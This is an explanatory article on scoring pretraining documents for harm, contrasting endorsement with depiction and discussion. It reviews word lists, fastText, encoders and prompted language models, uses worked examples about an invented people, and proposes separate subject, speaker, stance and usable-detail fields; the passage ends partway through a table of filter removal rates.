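# Telling Endorsement of Harm from Depiction and Discussion When Scoring Training Documents

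## What a harm scorer does and how text can involve harm

A document harm scorer is a program that gives a text a label or a number for how harmful it is. It may be a list of forbidden words, a classifier (a model trained on labelled examples), or a large language model given written instructions. Developers run these scorers on text collected for training language models, and use the scores to help decide which web pages or forum threads to keep.

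Most of that text goes into pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The model learns most of what it knows this way, over hundreds of billions of tokens, and later stages turn it into an assistant. The text comes largely from crawls of the public web, and nobody wrote it to train models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that common pretraining datasets contain toxic, abusive and even illegal material.

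Developers who leave this material in the training data can try to remove the knowledge from the finished model, but the methods for doing so often miss some of it or damage other abilities, as Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Their team at the AI company Anthropic therefore removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training began. Other developers look for hate speech, sexual content, encouragement of self-harm or fraud.

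Harm scoring has to be automated because of the volume of documents. The pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) scored 34.2 billion documents for safety and for three aspects of writing quality, and kept 23.2 billion. A person judging one document a second without stopping would need more than a thousand years to get through the original set.

### From a score to a decision

Chen and colleagues used a harm scorer in the simplest way. They scored every document, dropped those that scored above a threshold of 0.939, and trained on the rest. Filtering lowered the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on tests of harmless abilities did not drop significantly.

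Scorers that need less compute often run first. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline for filtering out text that might help someone make a biological weapon. A program checks each document against a list of terms such as "pathogen" and keeps those with fewer than two listed terms, which were about 92% of the pretraining documents. The rest can go to a trained classifier that estimates the probability that each document is unsafe, and the pipeline removes those above a threshold.

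Harm scorers use different scales. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, graded each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe) and treated 3 and above as harmful. *From Data to Device* (2026), a paper on a small German-first model, measures the share of a page's words that appear on a profanity list and sets the limit at 0.005, or one word in 200, so that a long page is not removed for a single swear word.

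Outsiders can seldom check how well this filtering works. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers do not release their filtering scripts and recent reports describe the filtering in very general terms. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists personal data and "not safe for work" content among its filtering targets, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work.

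### Ways a text can involve harm

"Harmful" covers several different relations between a text and the harm in it.

Depiction shows harmful acts or speech, as a novel or an eyewitness account does. Discussion treats harm as a subject, by reporting it, explaining it, warning about it or arguing about it. Endorsement presents harm as good, justified or something that should be done, openly or by implication. These can overlap. A war memoir may depict a massacre and discuss its causes, and a propaganda film may depict one in order to endorse it. The memoir and the film differ in stance, the attitude a text expresses toward the harm it contains, which may be for, against, neutral or unclear.

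Whatever its stance, a text can contain usable detail, meaning instructions or facts that a reader could act on to cause harm. An exposé can condemn a poisoning and still explain how to commit one by giving the substance, the dose and the supplier. The safety policy in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which governs what Google's model may write, covers both endorsement and usable detail under dangerous content. It lists "promoting" suicide, which is endorsement, and "instructing" in activities that could cause real harm, which is usable detail. A scorer built for hate speech has to consider stance, though one built for weapons information may reasonably ignore it.

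Much of the difficulty with hate speech comes from the difference between using words and mentioning them. People use words when they assert them or do something with them, and mention words when they quote them or talk about them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Quotation* (2005), "Jim went to Paris" uses the word "Jim" to talk about a man, while "'Jim' has three letters" mentions it to talk about the word itself.

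Logicians use this distinction. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, argued that to say anything about a sentence, such as that it is true, one must use the sentence's name rather than the sentence itself. Putting the sentence in quotation marks is one way to form such a name. Quine, in *Mathematical Logic*, first published in 1940, held that a quotation counts as a single word, so the statement inside it is not part of the statement around it.

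The distinction between use and mention is less clear in ordinary writing. A newspaper can use and mention the same words at once. When it reports that a court said a law "makes no sense", the quoted words report the ruling and show how the court phrased it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* that people arguing online often leave out quotation marks. A writer can also quote a slogan approvingly, so mention is only a clue to the writer's stance.

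### The same claim in five texts

Each of the texts below is fifteen words long and involves the claim that Velnians, an invented people, are vermin. The scorer calculates the share of a text's words that appear on a list, which includes "vermin".

| Kind of text | Text | Stance towards the claim | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | Velnians are vermin. Everybody on this street knows it and nobody dares to say so. | For | 1/15 |
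| Rebuttal | "Velnians are vermin" was a lie in my grandmother's day and is a lie now. | Against | 1/15 |
| News report | Councillor Harl told Tuesday's meeting that "Velnians are vermin", and two members left the room. | Neutral | 1/15 |
| Novel | "Velnians are vermin," said the governor, and he bolted the granary against the hungry children. | Against, by implication | 1/15 |
| Opinion column | We wish those families well, but no prudent household waits until its pantry is overrun. | For, by implication | 0 |

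The post, the rebuttal, the report and the novel get the same score, about 0.067, so no threshold can separate them. The column scores zero because it shares no word with the claim, even though its readers know which families it means. Any threshold that lets some document through will therefore let the column through.

A limit of one word in 200 would not help, because all four texts that contain the claim are far above it. In longer documents the limit does separate some texts from others, but by length. A 150-word rebuttal that quotes the slur once goes over the limit, while a 400-word tirade that uses it once stays under.

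A scorer that weighs every word can sometimes do better, since "lie" appears in the rebuttal and not in the post. But "It is a lie that Velnians are vermin, not the truth" and "It is the truth that Velnians are vermin, not a lie" contain the same words and take opposite sides. Any scorer that ignores word order must give them the same score, however much data it was trained on.

Real rebuttals repeat what they rebut. Gligorić and colleagues examined 1,826 pairs of a hateful or false statement and a reply to it, and found that the longest run of text shared within a pair averaged 3.44 words, slightly longer than the three-word claim about the Velnians. They also found that language models of the time misclassified many of the replies as harmful.

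### Two errors and one threshold

A scorer that responds to a text's subject rather than its stance wrongly flags discussion and depiction, such as the rebuttal, the report and the novel. It also misses endorsement that avoids the expected words, as the column does.

Three measures summarize these errors. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the scorer flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the scorer flags. Suppose that only the post and the column are harmful, and that a better scorer, one that uses some context, gives the post 0.95, the novel 0.75, the rebuttal 0.70, the report 0.55 and the column 0.40.

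| Threshold | Flagged texts | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Post | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.60 | Post, novel, rebuttal | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.35 | All five | 2 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

Lowering the threshold keeps every text the scorer has already flagged and adds more. In a large corpus, the added texts will nearly always include both harmful ones, which means fewer misses, and harmless ones, which means more false flags. Raising the threshold does the reverse. Changing the threshold doesn't change how the scorer ranks the texts, so avoiding this trade-off requires a different scorer that ranks the column above the rebuttal.

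Because toxic pages are a small share of the web, a harm scorer can have a low false positive rate and still be wrong about most of the pages it flags. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) sorts pages into Safe, Topical and Toxic. It estimates that 2.1 to 4.1% of pages in web corpora are toxic and that 3.4 to 10.6% merely discuss a harmful topic. Suppose that, within those ranges, 30 of 1,000 pages are toxic and 70 discuss harm. A scorer that flags all 100 has perfect recall and a false positive rate of about 7% (70 of 970 non-toxic pages). But its precision is only 30%, because 70 of the 100 pages it flags are harmless.

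Measured precision can be much lower. When Minder and colleagues used a stronger language model to re-grade 975 documents that their classifier had scored 5, it rated only 2.7% as severe and 61% as benign. Typical mistakes included safety data sheets, source code and domain registration records. The stronger model may also be wrong, and a page that is not severe may still be bad, but these caveats are unlikely to account for such a wide gap. The audit covered only documents scoring 3 or more, so it does not provide an estimate of how many harmful pages the classifier scored too low.

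An audit of four pretraining filters, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), reports both errors. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences in a sample of 500, including one about how warts are examined, which a toxicity classifier had flagged. That figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary web text, because the sample was deliberately weighted towards sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The audit also reports that the filters often let explicit hate speech through. The evidence for this is weaker, because much of it comes from guardrail models (classifiers built to check a deployed model's inputs and outputs), and the annotators disagreed with those models about as often as with the filters.

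The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is. A common default is the threshold that maximises F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and so treats the two as equally important. For some purposes, this threshold removes too little. *DETER* (2026) aimed to remove medical text, but the F1-maximising threshold would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus, and even a few such documents are enough for a model to start learning the subject. The experiment instead removed the highest-scoring documents until the removed documents made up 20% of all tokens. O'Brien and colleagues also chose to over-filter because they were worried about missing documents that should be removed.

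Minder and colleagues set a low threshold for a different reason. In their main method, a flagged page stays in the corpus and a language model adds a short comment on the values at stake, so a false positive only adds an unneeded comment to a harmless page. But they also trained a comparison model that learned nothing from pages at or above the same threshold, a score of 3. This excluded 27.6 billion tokens, or 5.5% of the training text, including safety data sheets.

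## Writing a label that separates stance from subject matter

Anyone building a harm scorer has to write a definition of harm before choosing a program to detect it. Annotators, prompted models and trained classifiers all apply that definition, so a confusion in it affects scores throughout the corpus. A common confusion is to put severity, subject and stance on a single scale.

### One scale for everything

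Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, published a scoring prompt of this kind in full. They wanted to make a model safer during pretraining and needed a score for every web page. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read a sample of pages and gave each a score from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), with a short reason. These are some of the criteria:

| Score | What earns it |
|---|---|
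| 0 | No profanity, adult themes, violence or references to illegal activities |
| 1 | Mild profanity; casual mentions of stressful topics |
| 2 | Mild medical, legal or financial advice without professional endorsement or disclaimers |
| 3 | Stereotypes; moderate violence; brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crimes |
| 4 | Strong profanity; extremist beliefs or conspiracy theories; encouraging self-harm or violence |
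| 5 | Hate speech; calls to action against a group; promoting or teaching harmful acts |

The model has to give the highest score that applies, and does not add points together.

A charity's suicide-prevention page might say, "If you are thinking of ending your life, ring us at any hour. If there are tablets in the house, ask a friend to keep them tonight." The page scores 3 because it briefly mentions self-harm. It also meets the criterion for a 2, mild medical advice without a disclaimer, but the higher score applies. Neither a disclaimer nor any explanation of the page's purpose would change the result, because no criterion lowers a score. A forum post urging the reader to end their life scores 4, or perhaps 5, since the prompt doesn't define the difference between "encouraging" self-harm and "promotion" of harmful acts.

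A developer who treats 3 and above as harmful, as Minder and colleagues did on their own 0-to-5 scale, would therefore flag both the charity and the forum post. Raising the threshold to 4 would avoid flagging the charity. But an article debunking a conspiracy theory still scores 4 because it is about a conspiracy theory. A war memoir with enough swearing also scores 4. The scale mixes criteria about what a text mentions, how it is worded, what it urges and what it teaches, and no threshold can separate them.

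The prompt does include an instruction to consider context and tone, so a capable model might well give the charity page a 0. But that would override the written criteria, and another model that applied them to the letter would give a different score. Plain misreading is a separate problem, which Maini and colleagues also found. Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a 4 to an article about home-made robotic sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". A better model would correct that mistake, but if it followed the criteria, it would give the charity page a 3 more reliably.

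The team wanted to miss as little unsafe text as possible, so it accepted many false flags. Its final score is the higher of two, one from a prompted language model and one from a small trained classifier. This combined scorer gave a higher score to 671, about a quarter, of the 2,548 held-out texts that GPT-4o-mini had scored 0. False flags mattered less than they would for a developer who deletes flagged pages, because the team rewrote much of its flagged text.

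Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used the same prompt in *Follow the Gradient*, which shares an author with *Safety Pretraining*. It served as the standard content-based method for cleaning Tulu 3, a set of 939,343 examples for fine-tuning (the later training that teaches a model to act as an assistant). They removed the worst-scoring 20% and trained small models on the rest. An automated attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request then succeeded 47.3% of the time on the Qwen model they tested, compared with 47.7% without filtering. When they instead removed the examples that would push a model's weights in the same direction as unsafe answers do, the rate fell to 37%. Tulu 3 contains little that looks harmful under any definition, so the result is almost no evidence of how well the prompt sorts web pages. But it suggests that every label in this section will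 miss some text that makes a model less safe, because a reader could see no harm in it.

### Dividing discussion from promotion

The main division in Mendu and colleagues' Safe, Topical and Toxic scheme is between discussing harm and promoting it. Each page gets one label in each of five categories: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as disinformation and conspiracy theories), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. Under self-inflicted harm, recovery programmes and clinical guidelines are Topical, while pages that romanticise suicide methods are Toxic. The charity page is Topical, the forum post is Toxic, and the debunking article is Topical under ideological harm.

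To test the scheme, the team built a benchmark called TTP-Eval. They started with a million random pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. GPT-4o, prompted to pick out anything remotely related to the five categories, cut these to about 50,000, and the team drew 491 pages spread across topics, including some unrelated ones. Two in-house experts, each with more than five years' experience of assessing such content, labelled every page independently. Their agreement was good for a judgement of this kind, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

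The team then wrote a prompt for GPT-4o that applies the scheme, and compared it with Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity. In finding Toxic pages, the prompt reached an F1 of 0.83, while Perspective reached 0.63.

Most of that gap comes from a difference in recall, not from separating stance from subject. The two differ little in precision (0.87 against 0.80) but a great deal in recall (0.79 against 0.51), so Perspective's main fault on this benchmark was missing Toxic pages. The paper points out that Perspective's training covers mostly hate, sexual content and bias. Perspective was not built to find fraud guides or health disinformation.

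The 0.83 may also be too high. GPT-4o chose the candidate pages, so endorsement too veiled for GPT-4o to connect with any harm had little chance of entering the test. The paper also describes refining the prompt to improve its results on TTP-Eval. The same wording did much worse on other models of the time, with an F1 of 0.64 on Gemini 2 Flash and 0.35 on Gemma 2 27B, so a definition that works with one model needs to be tested again with the next. The benchmark contains only 12 pages that are Toxic for self-harm, too few to show whether the prompt handles that category well. Pages that report hateful statements without endorsing them were a known source of error.

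Running GPT-4o over a whole corpus is expensive, so the team trained HarmFormer, a classifier with 149 million parameters, on 253,000 pages labelled with the prompt. HarmFormer's F1 on Toxic pages was 0.85, but its test set was also labelled with the prompt. The score therefore measures how well HarmFormer reproduces the prompt's labels, mistakes included, and isn't comparable to the prompt's own F1 of 0.83. On a more independent test, a collection of short texts that OpenAI released for testing moderation tools, the prompt scored 0.80, HarmFormer 0.73 and Perspective 0.66.

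The estimates of how much of the web is Toxic or merely Topical also came from this prompt, applied to a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. C4 and FineWeb are cleaned-up collections drawn from Common Crawl.

| Corpus | All harms: Toxic | All harms: Topical | Hate and violence: Toxic | Hate and violence: Topical | Sexual: Toxic | Sexual: Topical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
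| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.3% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.3% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

By these figures, a stance label matters most for hate and violence. In FineWeb, pages that discuss these subjects outnumber pages that promote them by more than ten to one, so a scorer that reacts to the subject would discard mostly news, history and argument. For sexual content in raw Common Crawl, harmful pages outnumber those that only discuss the subject, so the subject alone is a fair guide. Cleaning makes the problem worse, because C4 and FineWeb contain fewer shopping pages and more pages about news, health and law. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain, because the prompt's precision is probably lower on a whole corpus than on TTP-Eval, where Toxic pages are common.

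The scheme still doesn't separate endorsement from usable detail. Toxic covers both endorsing terrorism and giving detailed instructions for financial fraud, while tutorials on ethical hacking count as Topical, even though they may contain just as much that a criminal could use. A developer who wants to remove usable detail but doesn't mind keeping propaganda can't do so with these three labels.

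### Severity, dispute and counter-speech

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) grades the severity of chatbot answers from 0 to 4 in 11 topics, including weapons, self-harm and privacy invasion. It first sets out seven dimensions that make an answer more or less harmful, including whether the answer discusses, instructs or endorses, whether its attitude to the harm is warning, neutral or supportive, and whether it reports objectively or gives an opinion. These three are close to the distinctions a scorer of training documents needs, but the rubric then combines all seven dimensions into a single severity level.

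The paper's opening example ranks five answers to a question about building a bomb: a refusal, a discussion of why bombs are wrong, a general outline, step-by-step guidance, and guidance with links to materials and a cheer for blowing up the world. Only the last answer endorses harm, and it also gives the most usable detail. The ranking has no obvious place for an answer that cheers the bomber on but explains nothing.

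*BingoGuard* gives developers who need severity a good reason to record it explicitly. Many developers treat a classifier's confidence as a measure of how bad a text is. For answers that were actually unsafe, Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model from Meta, gave an average probability of "unsafe" above 0.9 at every severity level, so its confidence hardly distinguished a mild answer from a dangerous one. The experiments also show little agreement on where harm starts. Level 1 is the mildest kind of answer the rubric counts as harmful, and for privacy it includes discussion. The existing guardrails that Yin and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o with a prompt, flagged between 6.5% and 21.1% of level 1 answers.

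The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a guardrail model with a third label between safe and unsafe, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. To create the label, the team split its training data in half and trained two models on each half, one biased toward the unsafe label and one toward the safe label. The team then used each pair to label the other half, and marked a text as controversial when the two models disagreed.

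F1 scores change a lot depending on whether "controversial" counts as unsafe. On user prompts from the Aegis benchmark, the largest model scored 91.4 when it did and 76.0 when it didn't. On ToxicChat, another benchmark, the model scored 68.9 when it did and 82.8 when it didn't. The benchmarks evidently define harm differently, and a scorer can look good or bad depending on which definition it shares. But the "controversial" label marks a case as borderline without recording why. A veiled threat, a chemistry lesson and a rebuttal that quotes a slur could all receive it. The written policy also counts both depictions of violence and instructions for it as violent content, so the label does not specifically exempt fiction.

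*Introducing CAD* (Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) presented an older dataset that handled one kind of stance better. The Contextual Abuse Dataset contains about 25,000 Reddit entries. It divides abuse into three classes by target (an identity, an affiliation or a person) and has three classes for text that isn't abusive: neutral text, slurs used without hatred, and counter-speech. The counter-speech class covers replies that quote a racist comment to challenge it. According to *Graphically Speaking* (2025), which uses the dataset to study conversations, two trained annotators labelled each entry with the full thread in view and settled disagreements under expert supervision.

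Later users have mostly dropped the distinction. *Meta learning with language models* (2023) reports that counter-speech makes up only 0.8% of the dataset, or roughly 200 entries, and merges it with neutral text as "non-hateful". *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) counts neutral text, slurs and counter-speech together as negatives. Merging is reasonable when the only question is whether a text is abusive, but it hides how a scorer treats counter-speech. A scorer could flag all 200 entries and its overall false positive rate would rise by about one percentage point.

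### Four fields instead of one score

All these schemes ask one label to answer several questions. The better design is to ask the questions separately, store the answers, and decide afterwards which combinations to act on. Four fields cover most of what a document harm scorer needs:

- **Subject:** every kind of harm the text deals with, whatever its attitude.
- **Speaker:** whose words carry the harm, whether the author's, a quoted person's or a character's.
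- **Stance:** for, against, neutral or unclear. If the speaker is a quoted person or a character, this means the stance of the text around the words.
- **Usable detail:** none, partial, or enough to act on.

The speaker field is meant to stop a scorer from taking a quotation as the author's own view. A news report and a manifesto may contain the same sentence, and an annotator who has had to write "quoted person" in that field is less likely to assign the manifesto's stance to the report.

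Here are the fields for the charity page and three other invented documents, with the score each would get from a literal reading of the 0-to-5 prompt.

| Document | Subject | Speaker | Stance | Usable detail | 0-to-5 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The charity's suicide-prevention page | Self-harm | Author | Against | None | 3 |
| A report of a rally at which a politician calls for driving Velnians out of town | Hate | Quoted person | Neutral | None | 5 |
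| A graceful essay urging readers to starve themselves as a noble discipline | Self-harm | Author | For | None | 4 or 5 |
| A numbered procedure, as dry as a lab manual, for making a poisonous gas at home | Weapons | Author | Neutral | Enough to act on | 5 |

On the single scale, any threshold that flags the essay also flags the news report. With separate fields, a developer can flag only the essay by selecting texts whose stance is "for".

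That rule gets the fourth document wrong. The procedure contains no praise or call to action, so its stance is neutral, like the news report's, and a scorer that looked only at stance would pass it. Having a villain in a thriller recite it would change the speaker but not the recipe. For weapons, then, the rule should use subject and usable detail and ignore the other two fields. For hate speech, it should use subject and stance, with usable detail, such as the targets' home addresses, as an additional reason to flag a text.

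A developer who stores the fields can change these rules later without scoring the corpus again. If a first model turns out to be weak on the history of extremism, the developer can find the texts on that subject whose stance is neutral or against and put them back, which would not be possible with only a stored score of 4.

For *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to fill in 18 fields for each document, from reasoning depth to commercial bias, and released the results for more than three billion documents. They reject a single quality score because it merges several properties and prevents flexible filtering, which is also the argument made here against a single harm score. Yet they kept a single field for harm, which runs from safe through "mild concerns" and "nsfw" to harmful and illegal. Their guidelines tell the annotator that intent matters,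 but graphic medical descriptions still get the same value as pornography, and hate speech gets the same value as dangerous how-to guides.

Idahl and colleagues had also not yet tested whether filtering with their fields produces better models. The argument for four harm fields likewise rests on what the labels can express, and it still needs the same test.

### What the extra fields cost

The most serious objection is that scorers have to infer stance. The subject is usually clear from the text, but whether an author approves of it may depend on irony, on the site where the text appeared, or on the comment it answers. In the Contextual Abuse Dataset, annotators who could see the whole thread marked context as critical for a third of the abusive entries. A scorer reading a stray comment from a web crawl doesn't have the rest of the thread.

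Stance is easier to label when it is defined by what an ordinary reader would take the text to convey rather than what its author privately meant. Annotators can mark some of the remaining texts "unclear", but they shouldn't use that value to avoid hard cases. A developer should therefore count how often they use it and decide separately for each subject whether unclear texts stay in the corpus.

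Annotators may also disagree more as distinctions multiply, though the evidence for this is thin. In the *BingoGuard* paper, Yin and colleagues had at least three people grade each of 200 answers. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67, lower than the 0.77 on TTP-Eval. Fleiss' kappa was 0.53, but it is a stricter measure here because it treats a disagreement between levels 1 and 2 as seriously as one between 1 and 4. However, the two studies used different texts, annotators and scales, and Yin and colleagues describe their agreement as comparable to what earlier benchmarks reported for a safe-or-unsafe choice.

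A bigger concern is that full agreement becomes less likely with each added field. If two annotators agree on each of four fields 90% of the time, and their disagreements are unrelated, they will agree on all four for only about 66% of documents (0.9 to the fourth power). If a rule uses only two of the fields, they will agree on both for 81%. However, separate fields show what the annotators disagree about. When two annotators choose 2 and 4 on a merged scale, they may disagree about the tone, the danger or the meaning of the numbers, and the scores don't show which.

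Once a language model is reading the documents anyway, asking it to fill in four fields takes little more computing than asking for one, because most of the work is reading. The throughput figures for *propella-1* imply roughly 1,850 tokens read per document and only about 145 written, or eight per field. Labeling a very large corpus is still expensive. The largest *propella-1* model needs about 10.3 hours on one high-end graphics processor per million documents, so labeling the 34.2 billion documents that *CuraWeb* scored would take some 350,000 processor-hours.

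The method matters, however. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a classifier that receives a document and a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the content promotes violence. From the model's raw scores for the two answers, z_yes and z_no, it calculates

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

and answers yes when s is above 0.5. This suits separate fields well, since a developer can word and test each question on its own. But four questions mean four passes through the classifier, and unless the software can reuse its work on the document, that comes to nearly four times the reading. For a developer who could otherwise manage with a word list, any of these methods is a large new expense. A small classifier with several outputs, as HarmFormer has for its five categories, is a compromise.

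Test data may be harder to get than computing power. Each important combination of fields needs enough examples to measure errors on, and these combinations are rare. The 12 Toxic self-harm pages and the 200 pieces of counter-speech suggest that random sampling won't supply enough examples, so someone has to search for them.

Finally, a stance field gives writers a reason to fake a stance. Someone who wants a bomb recipe to survive filtering can put "for educational purposes only" at the top and a sentence of regret at the bottom. The 0-to-5 prompt shares this weakness slightly, because a disclaimer on medical advice removes the reason for a score of 2, but its highest-score rule stops the disclaimer from offsetting anything worse. Separate fields can offer the same protection if the definition of usable detail ignores statements of purpose, so that the recipe still counts as usable. Propaganda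 without instructions is harder to protect against. Annotators can judge stance by what most of the text argues and give little weight to its opening and closing lines, but a writer who weaves insincere doubts through the whole piece will sometimes get "neutral" or "unclear".

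## How word lists, classifiers and language models react to a mention of harm

A developer who has chosen a label still needs a program to apply it to billions of documents. Word lists cost almost nothing to run, but they can't distinguish a document that endorses harm from one that only depicts or discusses it. Language models can, but they cost far more and don't reliably apply the definition in their instructions.

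### Word lists

A program with a block list splits a page into words, looks each one up, and flags the page if it finds a match, or enough matches. It ignores the surrounding words, so "vermin" counts the same in a manifesto as in a dictionary.

C4, a cleaned-up web collection, is the best-documented case. Its makers started from an April 2019 crawl and dropped every page that contained any word from a block list. The list came from a search engine, which used it to keep rude words out of autocomplete suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version that skipped this step. The block list removed about 8% of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but about 21% of the tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion). The removed pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining ones about 430. A one-word rule should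 remove long pages more often, because they have more chances to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary, and the largely sexual groups held only 31% of the pages. Other groups covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. The researchers also read a small sample of removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual.

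The list also removed 42% of the pages that a dialect model classed as African American English, compared with 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned English. This gap may be inflated, because the dialect model was trained on tweets and swearing could itself affect which dialect the model assigns to a page. Even so, Dodge and colleagues recommended against using block lists on web text.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a later filter that reads only web addresses. It drops pages from 4.6 million listed domains and scores the words in other addresses, giving more weight to more severe words. The filter would usually pass a newspaper article that quotes a slur, because the slur is seldom in the address, but it would also usually pass a hateful post on an ordinary forum.

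Word lists are better suited to removing a subject entirely, whatever stance a document takes on it. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used them to remove most discussion of AI from a training corpus, and flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data.

### Averaging word weights

fastText, a classifier from Facebook's research lab, learns from labelled examples how strongly each word suggests harm. Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, trained it on more than a billion words in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, so it is cheap enough for a whole corpus.

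The program stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each word. To score a document, it averages the vectors of all the words, counting repeated words each time they occur. It then multiplies the average by one set of numbers for "harmful" and another for "safe", and converts the two results into probabilities.

Every step before the last is linear, so with two labels the calculation reduces to one fixed weight per word. If a(w) is the vector for word w, and b_harm and b_safe are the two sets of numbers, the weight is

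u(w) = (b_harm − b_safe) · a(w)

For a document of N words, the average weight m and the probability of harm p are

m = (u(w₁) + … + u(w_N)) / N

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

Here is the calculation for three of the fifteen-word texts about the Velnians, with invented weights. Words not shown have a weight of zero.

| Text | Weights | Sum | Average | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post | Velnians +6, vermin +15 | 21 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
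| Rebuttal | Velnians +6, vermin +15, lie +3, lie +3, grandmother's −3 | 24 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| Opinion column | wish −6, families −6, well −6, prudent −6, household −3, pantry −6, overrun +3 | −30 | −2.0 | 0.12 |

The rebuttal scores slightly above the post and far above the column, which politely endorses the claim. In this example "lie" has a positive weight, as it might if the training comments came from quarrels in which people called each other liars. A strongly negative weight would lower the rebuttal's score, but also that of a hateful post that accused the Velnians of telling lies.

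fastText can also learn vectors for short runs of words, called n-grams. With pairs of words, "lie that" and "truth that" can have different weights, so the program can tell "It is a lie that Velnians are vermin" from "It is the truth that Velnians are vermin". Joulin and colleagues found that adding pairs improved accuracy by 1 to 4% on tests of whether a text was positive or negative. But a denial is often many words away from the claim it denies, and a longer run such as "vermin was a lie" will seldom occur often enough in the training data for the program to learn a useful weight.

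### Encoders and their training labels

A fine-tuned encoder such as BERT also starts with a vector for each token. It then recalculates every vector several times, each time mixing in information from the tokens on both sides, and a small output layer turns the result into a score. The vector for "vermin" can therefore differ between the post and the rebuttal. Whether the output layer uses that difference depends on the training examples.

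Hateful comments are rare, so people who build datasets often search for slurs to find enough of them. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comments. Its makers found 1,000 by searching for "vermin", and annotators labelled 900 of these hateful. The makers picked the other 9,000 at random from comments without the word, and annotators labelled 100 of those hateful. A classifier that only checked for "vermin" would label 98% of the comments correctly. Learning to recognise rebuttals and news reports that contain the word could improve that by at most one percentage point, so training does little to teach a classifier to recognise them.

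The question that annotators answer can keep an encoder from learning to tell rebuttals from endorsements. If the question is "Does this comment contain hateful language?", an annotator can fairly answer yes for a rebuttal that quotes a slur. As Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) point out in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, hateful language in this sense may include hate speech that the author quotes, reports or condemns. If annotators label the other 100 "vermin" comments hateful too, the word-only classifier is right 99% of the time, and training penalises an encoder for telling the rebuttals apart. Collecting more comments labelled with the same question would not help.

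Earlier training can add its own associations. HateBERT, for example, is a version of BERT trained further on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse, where rebuttals are presumably scarce.

Like HarmFormer, many newer encoders learn from labels written by a language model, and so copy some of its mistakes. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters that checks chatbot prompts and answers. It reads the label names along with the text and answers several questions in one pass. Its training labels for 14 harm categories came from GPT-4.1, so where GPT-4.1 mistook a text's subject for its stance, GLiGuard may do the same.

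### Seven filters on the same web pages

Stranisci and Hardmeier published a benchmark of filters along with their survey of 55 technical reports at the AAAI conference in March 2026. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl and identified the people named in them. They looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. Their "post-colonial" group includes people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

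The seven filters are two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality filters, which keep pages that resemble Wikipedia or a collection of pages popular on Reddit. This is the share of mentions that each filter removed:

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list (used for C4) | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3% |
| Hate word list (Hatebase) | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
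| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
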